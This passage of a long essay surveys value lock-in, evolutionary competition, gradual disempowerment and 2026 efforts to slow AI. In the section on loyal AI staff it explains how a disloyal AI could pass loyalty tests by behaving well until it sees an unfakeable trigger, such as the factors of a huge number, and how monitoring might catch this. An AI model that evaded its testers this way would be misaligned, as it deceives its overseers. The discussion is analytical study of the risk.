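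*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the opposite objection, that humans would keep much more power than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. Even if wages disappeared, income would flow to the owners of capital, who would be human and could have AI invest it for them. People with money would still decide which films and ideas found a market. Those at the top of governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and they would be few enough to strike a deal. The likely result would be extreme concentration of power among humans. The author guesses that outcomes in which everyone loses power even though AI does what its makers intend are about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that does not do so.

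The same essay argues against treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss of control. A thermostat also takes a decision out of human hands. AI systems that act well on people's behalf might bring outcomes closer to what people want, which would be a gain in control as defined here.

Ownership may be a weaker protection than this objection assumes. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how the government spends it. Yet British monarchs lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious at the time, rather than through gradual drift. Demand may also be a weak protection if machines produce most of the culture that shapes people's tastes. Even if the objection succeeds, it offers little comfort to most people, because a future run by a few dozen owners would reflect human values only in the sense that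 a bargain among the dominant actors does.

People can lose influence without losing it permanently. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. The voters in Gilens and Page's data don't meet the second condition, since they could still organise, strike and vote.

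The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. He argues that all the feedback in their scenario makes matters worse, whereas in history people have usually fought over what a technology was doing to them. Kulveit and colleagues did anticipate the question of why nobody would stop the process, and answered that companies gaining from AI would use their growing wealth to influence the politics and culture that might restrain them.

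### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

The events of 2026 are a small test of this disagreement, because several people who run AI companies said they wanted to slow down while commercial and national rivalry pushed them to keep going. Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the AI company Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

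In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, pledged to do the same, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026).

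OpenAI went further later that month by pausing training of its latest models. It would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, September 2026). It also dropped a release planned for October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026). Jedlička expected this kind of resistance, and it put OpenAI at a disadvantage in a competitive market. But the decisions followed alarming failures in OpenAI's own systems, and a company whose software attacks other people's computers has selfish reasons to stop.

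Others declined to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had held back one of its own models (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, ETV Bharat, September 2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable (*Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, September 2026).

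By early October, some developers had restrained themselves, but no binding rule required their competitors to do the same. The Montreal Protocol made it costly for a country to stay out, but a company that ignored the White House accord would face no legal penalty and might win customers from companies that followed it.

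## Competition and selection as rivals to chosen values

Selection can displace a set of values across a whole civilisation if groups of people or machines with other values grow faster. This can happen even if everyone who holds the original values stays loyal to them and raises loyal children. Similarly, a cautious company that loses customers to a reckless one can keep its values, but they guide a smaller part of the industry each year.

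### How small advantages add up

Suppose one type of agent holds 1% of the world's resources, and its holdings grow 0.1 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. The ratio of its resources to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and rises by about 0.1% a year, so after *t* years it is roughly

(1/99) × e^(0.001*t*).

The type holds half of everything when this ratio reaches 1, which happens at *t* = ln(99)/0.001, or after about 4,600 years. If its advantage were one percentage point, it would need about 460 years.

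The type's share grows slowly at first. With the smaller advantage, it is still under 3% of all resources after 1,000 years and about 17% after 3,000, but it reaches 90% after 6,800. Even a type that began with a millionth of the world's resources would reach half in about 13,800 years, only three times as long as one that began with 1%.

The arithmetic assumes that the advantage lasts. Few of the practices that gave people an advantage in Egypt when the Great Pyramid was built, about 4,600 years ago, still do so now. Assadi thinks this is one reason choice and imitation seem to matter so much in the modern world. Technology changes so fast that conditions stop favouring a practice before it has had long to spread. He expects selection to become stronger again if technological change slows. Growth in income per person might also end then, and population growth could push people back towards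 subsistence, with little left to spend on what they value.

The type also has to keep its values. If each year 0.2% of its resources passed to heirs who lived like everyone else, its share would shrink despite its faster growth.

### Bostrom's two futures

Bostrom describes two ways competition might remove what people care about while technology and complexity keep advancing. Both involve "uploads", human brains emulated in software.

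In the first scenario, the "Mindless Outsourcers", uploads hire out parts of their own thinking. An upload that needs to do its accounts buys time on a specialised arithmetic module, then hires another module for language, and eventually one to make its personal decisions. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves may enjoy it, but they are less efficient and lose out to those that outsource. Eventually the economy might consist of modules trading with one another, with no conscious beings. Bostrom calls this an uninhabited society, because its wealth would benefit nobody. He allows that modules might need to be so closely integrated that human-like minds remain the most efficient way to combine them, but he sees no compelling reason to count on it.

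In the second, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are still conscious but have stopped joking, dancing and making friends. Humans evolved to like these things because it once helped them survive and reproduce. In a later economy, endless repetitive work might help more.

The comfort of modern life is weak evidence against either scenario. Incomes have been able to grow faster than population partly because people do not try to reproduce as much as they can, and partly because human reproduction is slow. Few men, for example, donate sperm as often as a clinic would accept it. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every week, and had enough hardware, there would be more than four quadrillion of them after a year. No economy could grow that fast, so the average upload would soon have barely enough to keep running.

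Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as ways of showing off, the way the peacock's tail has. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly could prove its quality with fewer resources. Some extravagant displays also have little value in themselves. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, for example, competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

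Losing the competition could mean dying out, or surviving in undiminished numbers while controlling an ever smaller fraction of the world. Bostrom considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the winners would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who mainly wants human ways of life to continue somewhere might find the second outcome acceptable.

### Why Bostrom thinks it would take a singleton

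If competition leads to a terrible outcome by default, Bostrom sees two possible remedies. The first is to stop the dangerous types from arising. He thinks this would fail, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and because growth and learning can change anyone's character. The second is to change the incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that still enjoy their lives, so that those minds could compete.

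A free market probably wouldn't do this unaided. More productive agents might steal from the others or claim empty space first. Some descendants of the original population would also come to want different things. And even if millions of people wanted worthwhile lives to continue into the distant future, each would know that their contribution made almost no difference, and might spend the money on something else.

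A single country that taxed outsourcing would fall behind countries that didn't, so selection would then act between countries. Its leaders might foresee this and drop the policy long before any rival overtook them. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, which has no outside rivals, could sustain such a policy.

The conclusion requires less than it seems to, because a stable alliance of leading powers would count as a singleton. But it also depends on the claim that a less productive power must eventually abandon its policy or become marginal or extinct. Such a power might avoid both if territory were much harder to take than to hold. Bostrom himself warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

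### Hanson on descendants and drifting cultures

The economist Robin Hanson expects selection to change what our descendants want as well as how they live. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he argues that humans have a jumble of desires that led them to have descendants in the environments where those desires evolved. These desires work badly when conditions change. For instance, contraception lets people satisfy a desire for sex without having children. A mind that simply wanted more descendants, and knew that it did, would adapt better to new conditions. Hanson predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will have such minds, whether they are biological or artificial.

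A world government wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If it decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who were good at winning its approval. Hanson sees only one way out, which is for a strong government of the whole civilisation to stop evolution or nearly stop it. He thinks this would risk gradual decay and wouldn't be worth it. In a later addition, he allows that there may be stable arrangements in which maximising reproduction also serves other values, though they might be hard to maintain.

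Hanson doesn't think better engineering of individual minds would solve the problem. In a 2018 passage that Tomasik quotes, he imagines AI systems that store their values in a small, well-protected part of their code. No single system's values would change much, but the population's values would still drift as some systems gained influence at the expense of others. He says people may one day coordinate to stop value drift, but he doubts they are close to being able to.

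His later work on "cultural drift" concerns the opposite danger, a lack of selection. In the past, many small, poor societies lived near one another, and those with harmful customs tended to starve, lose wars or copy their neighbours. Today a few large cultures are rich and mostly at peace, so they can keep harmful customs for a long time, while activists and new ideas change their customs faster than before. Hanson summarises the problem in the title of a 2026 blog post, "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift". According to his university page, *Robin D. Hanson*, he regards cultural drift as the underlying cause of the worldwide fall in fertility. He worries that civilisations will keep rising and falling unless people find a gentler way to eliminate bad customs than mass death and fragmentation.

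Falling fertility has other plausible causes, including the cost of raising children and women's wider choice of careers. Hanson's "drift" also differs somewhat from value drift as defined here, because a custom can spread without any test of whether it helps a society survive and still be one that earlier generations would have accepted on reflection. But if he is right about fertility, groups with more children could eventually replace the cultures that drifted, and selection would return without anyone planning it.

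### Assadi's three conditions

The rise of farming is Assadi's main evidence that competition can redirect the whole species. The writer Jared Diamond called it the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. He thinks humanity could avoid another such change under any of three conditions:

- A world government bans practices that bring a competitive advantage but lead somewhere people don't want to go.
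- Separate powers coordinate strongly enough to restrain themselves without a government above them.
- Defence has such an advantage that each group can ignore its competitors.

His example of coordination is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one spot a day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Rival states have a harder task, since each may hide its real strength, and none can easily prove that it will keep its word once it has gained from a deal. Technology might help, for example if two states build machines together to enforce a treaty, but it might also help cheats. The winner of a 2015 programming contest wrote innocent-looking weapons-inspection code that would identify an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead.

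Assadi turns the conditions into a lower bound on the chance that humanity fails to choose its future:

P(failure) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Suppose someone gives world government a 40% chance, coordination a 30% chance if there is no world government, and a strong defensive advantage a 30% chance if both are absent. The chance that competition prevents a chosen future is then at least 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29%. If there is also a 20% chance that humanity dies out or loses power to uncontrolled AI first, the figure falls to about 24%. These are lower bounds because each of the three conditions makes a chosen future possible but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a world government could last a million years and then break up into competing states.

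To bring the bound below 1%, someone would have to think each condition about 78% likely even if the earlier ones had failed. Assadi wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility, and he doesn't defend any particular figures.

The formula is a lower bound only if humanity is certain to fail when all three conditions are absent. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that uncontrolled competition would leave chosen values intact would have to halve the 29%. Several writers have argued that competition might leave those values intact.

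### Copying the winner's strategy

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has argued that selection needn't favour selfish or pointless goals. In a 2013 essay that Tomasik quotes in *The Future of Darwinism*, he imagines that he wants to fill the universe with happy people while a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself. Christiano would first gather resources just as the rival did, or join with others to stop the rival, and would start making people happy only once his own share was safe. He later named the general idea the "strategy-stealing assumption". If agents can copy whatever strategy works best, regardless of their goals, then their goals don't put them at a disadvantage.

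Carl Shulman made a similar argument about settling space in 2012, claiming that spreading happiness to the stars is little harder than just spreading. How much caring about welfare slows a group's growth depends on how much the group spends on it while still competing for territory. Suppose a civilisation that reinvested everything would grow by 5% a year. If it diverted a thousandth of its investment to welfare, its growth would fall by 0.005 percentage points, and a rival that reinvested everything and started with 1% of all resources would need about 92,000 years to reach half. If it diverted a tenth, the rival would need only about 920 years. A civilisation that spent nothing on welfare until its territory was secure would lose no growth during the competition. But this reasoning treats welfare as something to buy with spare resources. If miserable workers produced more than contented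 ones, treating workers decently would slow growth directly.

Even on Christiano's account, competition would change which values have power, because it would favour patience. An investor who spends less of her wealth each year ends up with more of it. By the earlier arithmetic, if she starts with 1% of the world's wealth and spends one percentage point less each year than everyone else, her share would grow to half in about 460 years. Christiano concludes that the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then. This outcome would suit far-sighted altruists better than people whose values are mostly about enjoying life now, who are probably the majority.

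Tomasik accepts that some altruism could survive in this way, but he expects it to remain a minority value because companies and states can be just as strategic as altruists. He doesn't see how caring about the next million years would help anyone displace them. Egoists who expect to live forever would also have reason to be patient. And he thinks much of today's altruism comes from emotions that don't serve any long-term plan, so competition might eliminate it.

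### Capital and steady shares

In 2014 Christiano gave an economic reason to expect the balance of values to become steadier. At present a large part of the world's income goes to workers, whose values their employers don't control, and children only partly share the values of the parents who leave them money. Machines could take on their owners' values much more closely. If machines did most of the work, most new wealth would also come from returns on capital. Someone who owned 1% of the world's resources could then keep 1% as the world grew, and their values would keep the same influence. Christiano didn't think the claim very likely to be true, according to Tomasik, who discusses it in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*

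One of Tomasik's replies concerns luck, since some people invest in Google and others in Pets.com, an online shop that failed in 2000. Christiano agreed that his own argument implies only that shares are steady "in expectation", which is a weak kind of stability. If 100 value systems each own 1% of the world and a long series of fair gambles leaves one of them with everything, the other 99 have disappeared, even though each started with an expected share of 1%. Investors could protect themselves by all buying a slice of the whole market, but they can't buy some advantages there, such as having been a close college friend of a future president.

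Wars can also destroy capital very unequally, as Ben Kuhn pointed out in a comment on Christiano's essay. Christiano answered that if half of all capitalists were wiped out at random, each one's expected share would stay the same. Tomasik objects that losses in war aren't random, because people with similar values tend to live in the same places, and Germany suffered heavy losses in the Second World War partly because of what its government valued.

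The argument also depends on property rights lasting, but Tomasik points out that almost every political institution that once looked robust has fallen, from the Egyptian dynasties to the Soviet Union.

Coalitions are a more serious problem for Christiano's view than luck, because they can change even a value's expected share of control. A majority may tax away the fortunes of the richest, and states may band together against a power that seems likely to dominate them. Christiano conceded that if 10% of people held some value, everyone else might cooperate to stamp it out. But it is hard to predict who will lose out. Tomasik allows that, as far as anyone can tell in advance, a value's expected control is roughly proportional to its current share of wealth and power, provided that values stay fixed.

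Today's values may not control the far future. If most of them change beyond recognition within 1,000 years, owning more wealth now won't give people's values more influence then. A family could keep a 1% share of wealth throughout that time and end up spending it on something its founder would have hated.

### Where copying fails

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the strategy-stealing assumption in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He separates two problems that writers on competition often treat as one. In the first, such as an arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less, so a reliable agreement would leave both better off. He is fairly optimistic that better technology will help with such cases. The second problem is harder. It arises when one side's values give it an advantage, since that side may have no reason to agree to anything.

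His main example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy would let an agent reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't want to do this, because it needs the matter for paperclips. Neither would someone who wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people, so the two could agree to slow down. A locust would refuse, because it wants to burn galaxies. Others could match its speed only by burning the galaxies they were competing for.

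More ordinary differences in values could matter too. An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't copy a strategy that requires it. People who want to protect frail biological humans have a weak point their enemies can attack. An agent that doesn't mind what its successors value can build them faster, because it doesn't need to check their values. Some agents may also win by being reckless, even if they would regret the results on reflection.

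Carlsmith admits that he chose the rival to suit his argument. The strategy-stealing assumption holds without exception only if no possible set of values has any advantage over good ones, which would be very surprising. But competition may never produce a full locust, and some bad agents will have handicaps of their own. He worries more generally that selection would favour any agent that came to want power for its own sake, so the values in charge could gradually move towards the locust's.

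The obvious remedy is to forbid people to create locusts, or to limit how fast anyone can expand. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a lot of this kind of control. He also finds it frightening, because a power able to prevent dangerous values from arising could also suppress harmless ones and end experiment and growth. He compares such a power to the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

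How much control is worth accepting depends partly on how bad a world of locusts would be. They would need to build spaceships and outwit one another, so they would probably be highly intelligent. If any sufficiently intelligent mind that models itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. Carlsmith is much less sure that their world would contain joy or kindness to the weak.

### How defence could end the competition

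Defence dominance might make such control unnecessary. The faster-growing type in the worked example needs room to expand. Once every star system has an owner and nobody can profitably take one from anyone else, a more productive neighbour can use its own territory more efficiently but can't expand into yours. You can then spend your resources on art, children or prayer without losing your territory, and altruists who had copied the locusts' strategy during the race can safely stop.

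Even an imperfect defence could deter attackers. If attackers had to use more than ten times the resources defenders did, conquering a group that put a tenth of its resources into defence would take more than the group owned. That would deter anyone who wanted its resources, but it might not deter an enemy who hated the group's values and was willing to fight at a loss.

Assadi's historical example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced foragers from good land on the continents, but for a long time they couldn't reach the most remote islands, so the islanders could keep foraging without competing. The sea protected them only until outsiders had better ships. Space might offer more lasting protection, since in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them.

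It is uncertain whether defence will have the advantage before then. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance at perhaps 80%, and infers that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident about this, which seems to surprise him. The comments also mention vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Strong borders would not protect anyone if a small group could trigger it.

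Each group would also have to manage competition among its own members, because the same selection could operate inside its borders. Once defence becomes dominant, it protects whoever holds the territory at that time. In the worked example with the smaller advantage, the original majority would keep about 97% of all resources if defence became dominant after 1,000 years, but less than 1% if it became dominant after 10,000.

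## Whether technology could fix values for good

Secure borders would protect a civilisation from its rivals, but its values could still change from within, as children disagree with their parents and officials reinterpret old rules. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it possible to prevent such changes. An institution run by suitable AI systems could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

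Finnveden and colleagues claim that such an institution is feasible, but they say little about how likely anyone is to build one. They don't assume it would be possible as soon as AGI arrives, since developing stable enough systems could take more time and a lot of money. They also don't assume superhuman AI, because systems about as capable as people would be enough.

### Storing values in minds

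Old documents often can't settle new questions, because the people who wrote them recorded too little of what they thought. Adams wrote three volumes in defence of American constitutions, yet nobody can tell from them whether he would have let a computer program serve as a judge. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing values in whole minds, which later officials could question about cases the founders never imagined. Such a mind could be an emulation of a founder's brain, or a purpose-built AI that had discussed many borderline cases with the founders and held enough data about the founders to predict their opinions. MacAskill, in his essay for Forethought, compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, rather than leaving the job to the Supreme Court.

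Suppose the founders want political decisions to stay democratic forever. Two thousand years later, most citizens are digital, and a rich candidate plans to win an election by making a million copies of himself. The constitution gives each person one vote but doesn't define a person. Officials could start up the stored mind, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. Afterwards they could return it to its original state, so that experience wouldn't gradually change its outlook.

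An emulated founder might be a poor guardian, though. People want things for themselves as well as for their causes, so copies of one person could fight over whose happiness comes first. Finnveden and colleagues think that newly designed AI would give founders more control over the guardian's goals, and they expect it to arrive before brain emulation.

### Copies and votes

A stored mind is a long string of ones and zeros, and stray radiation or a hardware fault can flip any of them. The simplest form of error correction is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the copies err independently. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are, which has a probability of

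3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,400. With 11 copies, at least six must be wrong. There are 462 ways to choose six copies out of 11, so the probability is about

462 × 0.01⁶ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or roughly 1 in 2.3 billion. (Cases with seven or more wrong copies add less than 1% to this.) Eight extra copies cut the error rate by a factor of more than 600,000.

Voting also works over very long periods if machines repair errors as they go. Suppose a stored bit has one chance in 100 billion of flipping on any given day, and someone wants to keep a petabyte of data, about 8 quadrillion bits, for a billion years. With a single copy, about 97% of the bits would flip at least once. With three copies that a machine compares and corrects every day, almost 900,000 bits would still go wrong. With five, the chance of even one lasting error would be about 1 in 34,000. Voting can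 protect calculations too, if several machines do each step and pass on the most common answer. This adds a modest amount of work, since a computation of *w* steps then needs on the order of *w* log *w* steps.

A fire or an earthquake can destroy a whole computer, so the copies also need to be in different places. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculated how many copies an owner would need to have a chance of keeping something for ever. If each copy has a fixed chance μ of being destroyed in each period, and the owner replaces lost copies from the survivors, the chance of losing all *N* copies in the same period is μ^*N*. This risk recurs every period, so no fixed number of copies is enough. With two copies and a 10% risk to each, the owner has a 1% chance of losing everything in each period, and only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through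 1,000 periods.

However, the number of copies needs to grow only with the logarithm of time. In the same example, suppose the owner keeps at least 2 log₁₀(*t*) copies in period *t*, which means two copies in period 10, six in period 1,000 and 18 in period one billion. The chance of losing everything in period *t* is then at most 1/*t*². These chances shrink fast enough that eventual loss is not certain, and an owner who reaches period 10 with the data intact has at least a 90% chance of keeping it forever.

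### When every copy makes the same mistake

This arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently. That is reasonable for radiation striking computers on different continents, but much less so for judgments made by identical minds. In the election case, someone might argue that voting has become unnecessary because an AI can predict how every citizen would vote. If the argument persuades one copy by exploiting a blind spot in the stored mind, it will probably persuade the others.

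Suppose each copy still errs 1% of the time, but a tenth of those errors come from arguments that fool every copy at once. Three copies will then reach a wrong majority about 0.12% of the time. With 11 copies the rate falls to about 0.1%, and even a million copies would do no better. If the institution held one such vote a year, it would have an even chance of making a shared mistake within about 700 years.

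Sandberg and Armstrong expect the same problem with physical backups. They think that in practice, threats that affect every copy at once will eventually become the main risk, and beyond some point making more copies won't help. One such threat is a fault in the system that detects and replaces lost copies. An owner could run several independent replacement systems, but the matter that stores the copies might still prove unstable in the very long run.

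Finnveden and colleagues propose making the copies less alike. The institution could give each one a different summary of the case, with the evidence and arguments reordered, and let some copies advise on how to brief the rest. If the verdicts differed, something irrelevant must have influenced them. A less informed copy could also review a faithful summary of a better informed copy's conclusions, and object if they broke a rule that the founders never wanted broken. These checks would catch many errors, but they would miss an unsound argument that persuaded every copy however it was briefed. A sound argument would also persuade them all, so unanimity wouldn't show whether the copies were right or had all made the same mistake.

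An institution that feared drift enough could refuse to consider troublesome arguments, either by using simple AI systems to recognise and block them or by stopping philosophical inquiry altogether. Filtering would be difficult, because the simple systems would have to recognise dangerous reasoning that had fooled more capable minds. Finnveden and colleagues also allow that institutions that keep thinking might all reach similar conclusions, perhaps because there are moral truths to find. In that case, only institutions that refused to think about certain questions could keep widely different values.

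### A staff that stays loyal

Preserving values only matters if someone acts on them. Human staff may not do so reliably, because they have their own ambitions and families and sometimes change their minds. AI staff might be more reliable, but only if someone solves the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues admit that people currently understand less about how to predict and control advanced AI than about how to predict and control one another.

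Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in would require solving only an easier version of the alignment problem. The AI systems wouldn't need to be more capable than humans. An institution that already dominated the world could ban competing AI, so it could use slow and expensive safety methods. Small imperfections might not matter much. For example, a system that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction has to stop every flagrant violation, but it doesn't have to resolve each borderline case as its makers would have. If alignment fails altogether, they expect AI with unintended goals to end up in charge, so failure wouldn't restore ordinary politics.

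The values of aligned AI systems could still drift. Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but a program that learns is supposed to change, and its goals may change along with its knowledge. People seem to store their values across many habits and intuitions, and AI may do the same.

The proposed remedy is to limit the power of any system that has been learning for a long time. Most AI workers could periodically return to a tested earlier state. For the few jobs that need long experience, such as designing a new reactor, an AI engineer might spend years on the work while copies that had spent much less time on it approved or rejected each step. These supervisors would only need to understand enough to recognise a plan that endangered the institution. Workers could aim to do whatever a central panel of stored minds would recommend, and ask when they were unsure, so they wouldn't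 need to hold the full set of values themselves.

The institution would also test its staff in simulated crises. Testers could hold thousands of conversations with copies of the same worker under different conditions and check its internal computations for signs of lying. A disloyal system might still pass by waiting for a signal the testers can't fake. For example, it could behave perfectly until it saw the prime factors of an enormous number that nobody has a practical way to factor. The system could check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers couldn't produce them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest extra supervision whenever an unprecedented input appears, together with tools for reading the system's intentions directly. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build highly transparent AI.

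Some of these methods would be monstrous if the workers could suffer. Finnveden and colleagues raise this problem but don't try to resolve it. They note that people might design minds that frequent resetting doesn't harm, and that unscrupulous founders might use the methods anyway.

### Keeping everyone else out

Finally, Finnveden and colleagues ask whether outsiders could overthrow an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power. Loyal AI would do every essential job, so a strike or an army mutiny couldn't bring the institution down. It could also make enough loyal AI workers to far outnumber potential rebels.

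In the extreme case, the institution could assign one AI to watch each person at all times. In 2022, renting computing power probably similar to or greater than a human brain's cost $10 an hour. A constant watcher for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade. Even at the slowest rate, the annual cost would fall to about $20 trillion after two decades and $3 trillion after three. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would have to stop people from building hugely destructive weapons, raising a rival army, or leaving to found an independent civilisation in space. Their main worry is computer security, because a hack might cripple a highly centralised world, while a more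 divided one would recover.

Natural disasters seem less dangerous. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk of a natural existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have a little over one chance in three of lasting a million years. Machines could do better. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people mainly by filling the air with dust and killing crops, which machines running on nuclear power don't need. In one or two billion years the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life, so an institution would have to leave to last longer than that. Colonies too far apart to talk could all carry the same values and agreed procedures for settling any differences if they met again.

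Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, and the argument about keeping AI systems loyal somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every possible source of drift. They are especially confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation that gave up growth and new technology could avoid most occasions for change. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

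These estimates concern what an institution could do once it had uncontested power. They don't include the chance that one gets such power or wants to use it this way.

### Other ways for values to last

Fixing values for good may not require a single world power. MacAskill suggests that individual countries could each set up an AI to enforce their own constitution. Two countries could also bind themselves to a treaty if each could inspect the other's military AI and confirm that it would obey the treaty. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), add that a country might make irrevocable commitments on its own. For example, it could build a system certain to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating hurt the country itself.

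Immortality would remove another source of change, since rulers could stay in office instead of handing over to successors with different ideas. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. It is unclear how much ageing has mattered so far. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that succession was by far the largest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Sandberg that suggests the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing. If Sandberg is right, immortality wouldn't help most dictators much unless they could also deal with coups and wars.

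Rulers who did die could design their successors. Most new minds after AGI will probably be artificial, and parents may eventually be able to choose the preferences of biological children too. MacAskill worries about people choosing their children's preferences even in free societies. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works similarly, parents who gave their children the approved opinions of the day could end that progress without meaning any harm.

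People might also alter themselves. A religious zealot could choose to become so certain of his faith that no evidence would ever change his mind. Communities might pressure members to make their hatred of some forbidden opinion permanent. A person whose new preferences include wanting to keep them has little reason to undo the change.

Finally, new inventions may run out. Technology has often upset older values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Such disruption would stop at "technological maturity", when a civilisation has discovered all the major technologies. Change might slow well before then, as discoveries became harder to make.

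MacAskill thinks these developments are fairly likely within our lifetimes. He expects the variance in how good the future will be (a statistical measure of how widely the possibilities spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Even a drop that large would leave most of the uncertainty in place, because it would narrow the standard deviation, which is closer to the everyday idea of spread, by only about 18%.

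### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can at first secure its power for only ten years. It spends those years finding a way to stay in power for 20 more, then uses the 20 to secure another 40. If each period is long enough to prepare a longer one, the government has reached what he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

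Suppose a regime has a 95% chance of surviving each of 30 periods, the first lasting 10 years and each later one lasting twice as long as the one before. The total length is

10 × (2³⁰ − 1) ≈ 10.7 billion years,

and the chance of surviving all of it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If the risk had stayed at 5% per decade, the regime would have had an even chance of falling within about 135 years. The result depends heavily on the odds in each period. At 80% per period, the chance of reaching the end is only about 0.1%. If the risk of failure also halved each time, the chance would be about 90%.

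The calculation shows how a modest early advantage could become permanent, but it is not evidence that any regime could keep doubling its security. It also covers only whether a government survives, and a government's values might change while it stays in power. If there were a separate 5% chance in each period that the regime lost its original values, the chance that the regime and those values both lasted would be under 5%.

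Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar process without an ambitious regime. A cautious society could first make itself secure for a few decades, then for centuries as its technology improved, and gradually become surer of what it wanted. Its values might become permanent without anyone being able to say when.

### Goals that won't hold still

Tomasik leans towards thinking goal preservation is pretty hard. He grants that intelligent agents have strong reasons to attempt it. He quotes an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which an agent that loves books will try hard to stop an arsonist from making it enjoy burning them. But Tomasik sees several ways the attempt could fail.

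There may be no single goal to protect. AGI might resemble an economy or an ecosystem, in which many parts pursue their own aims and nobody has set an aim for the whole. Even a single human brain has competing impulses. If a civilisation's values just result from its parts interacting, they will change as the parts do. Tomasik also considers the reply that a world government could program one goal into every member. Totalitarian states tried something similar and succeeded only briefly, but they couldn't reprogram their citizens. The central panel that Finnveden and colleagues propose is a milder version of the same reply.

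Tomasik suspects that AI could speed up value drift because its code would be easy to edit. The same ease of editing would help a world government and let a guardian undo unwanted changes, so the outcome would depend on who had access to the code.

Self-improvement may be the hardest case. Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI which rewrites itself a billion times, with a small independent chance of going wrong each time, is practically guaranteed to go wrong. If that chance were one in a million, the AI would have a 50% chance of failing within about 700,000 rewrites. A 90% chance of getting through all billion would require a risk below about 1 in 9.5 billion per rewrite. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI would have to prove each change correct before making it. Tomasik doubts that anyone can do this for systems that learn in ways nobody fully understands, particularly when a less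 intelligent version has to approve a more intelligent one.

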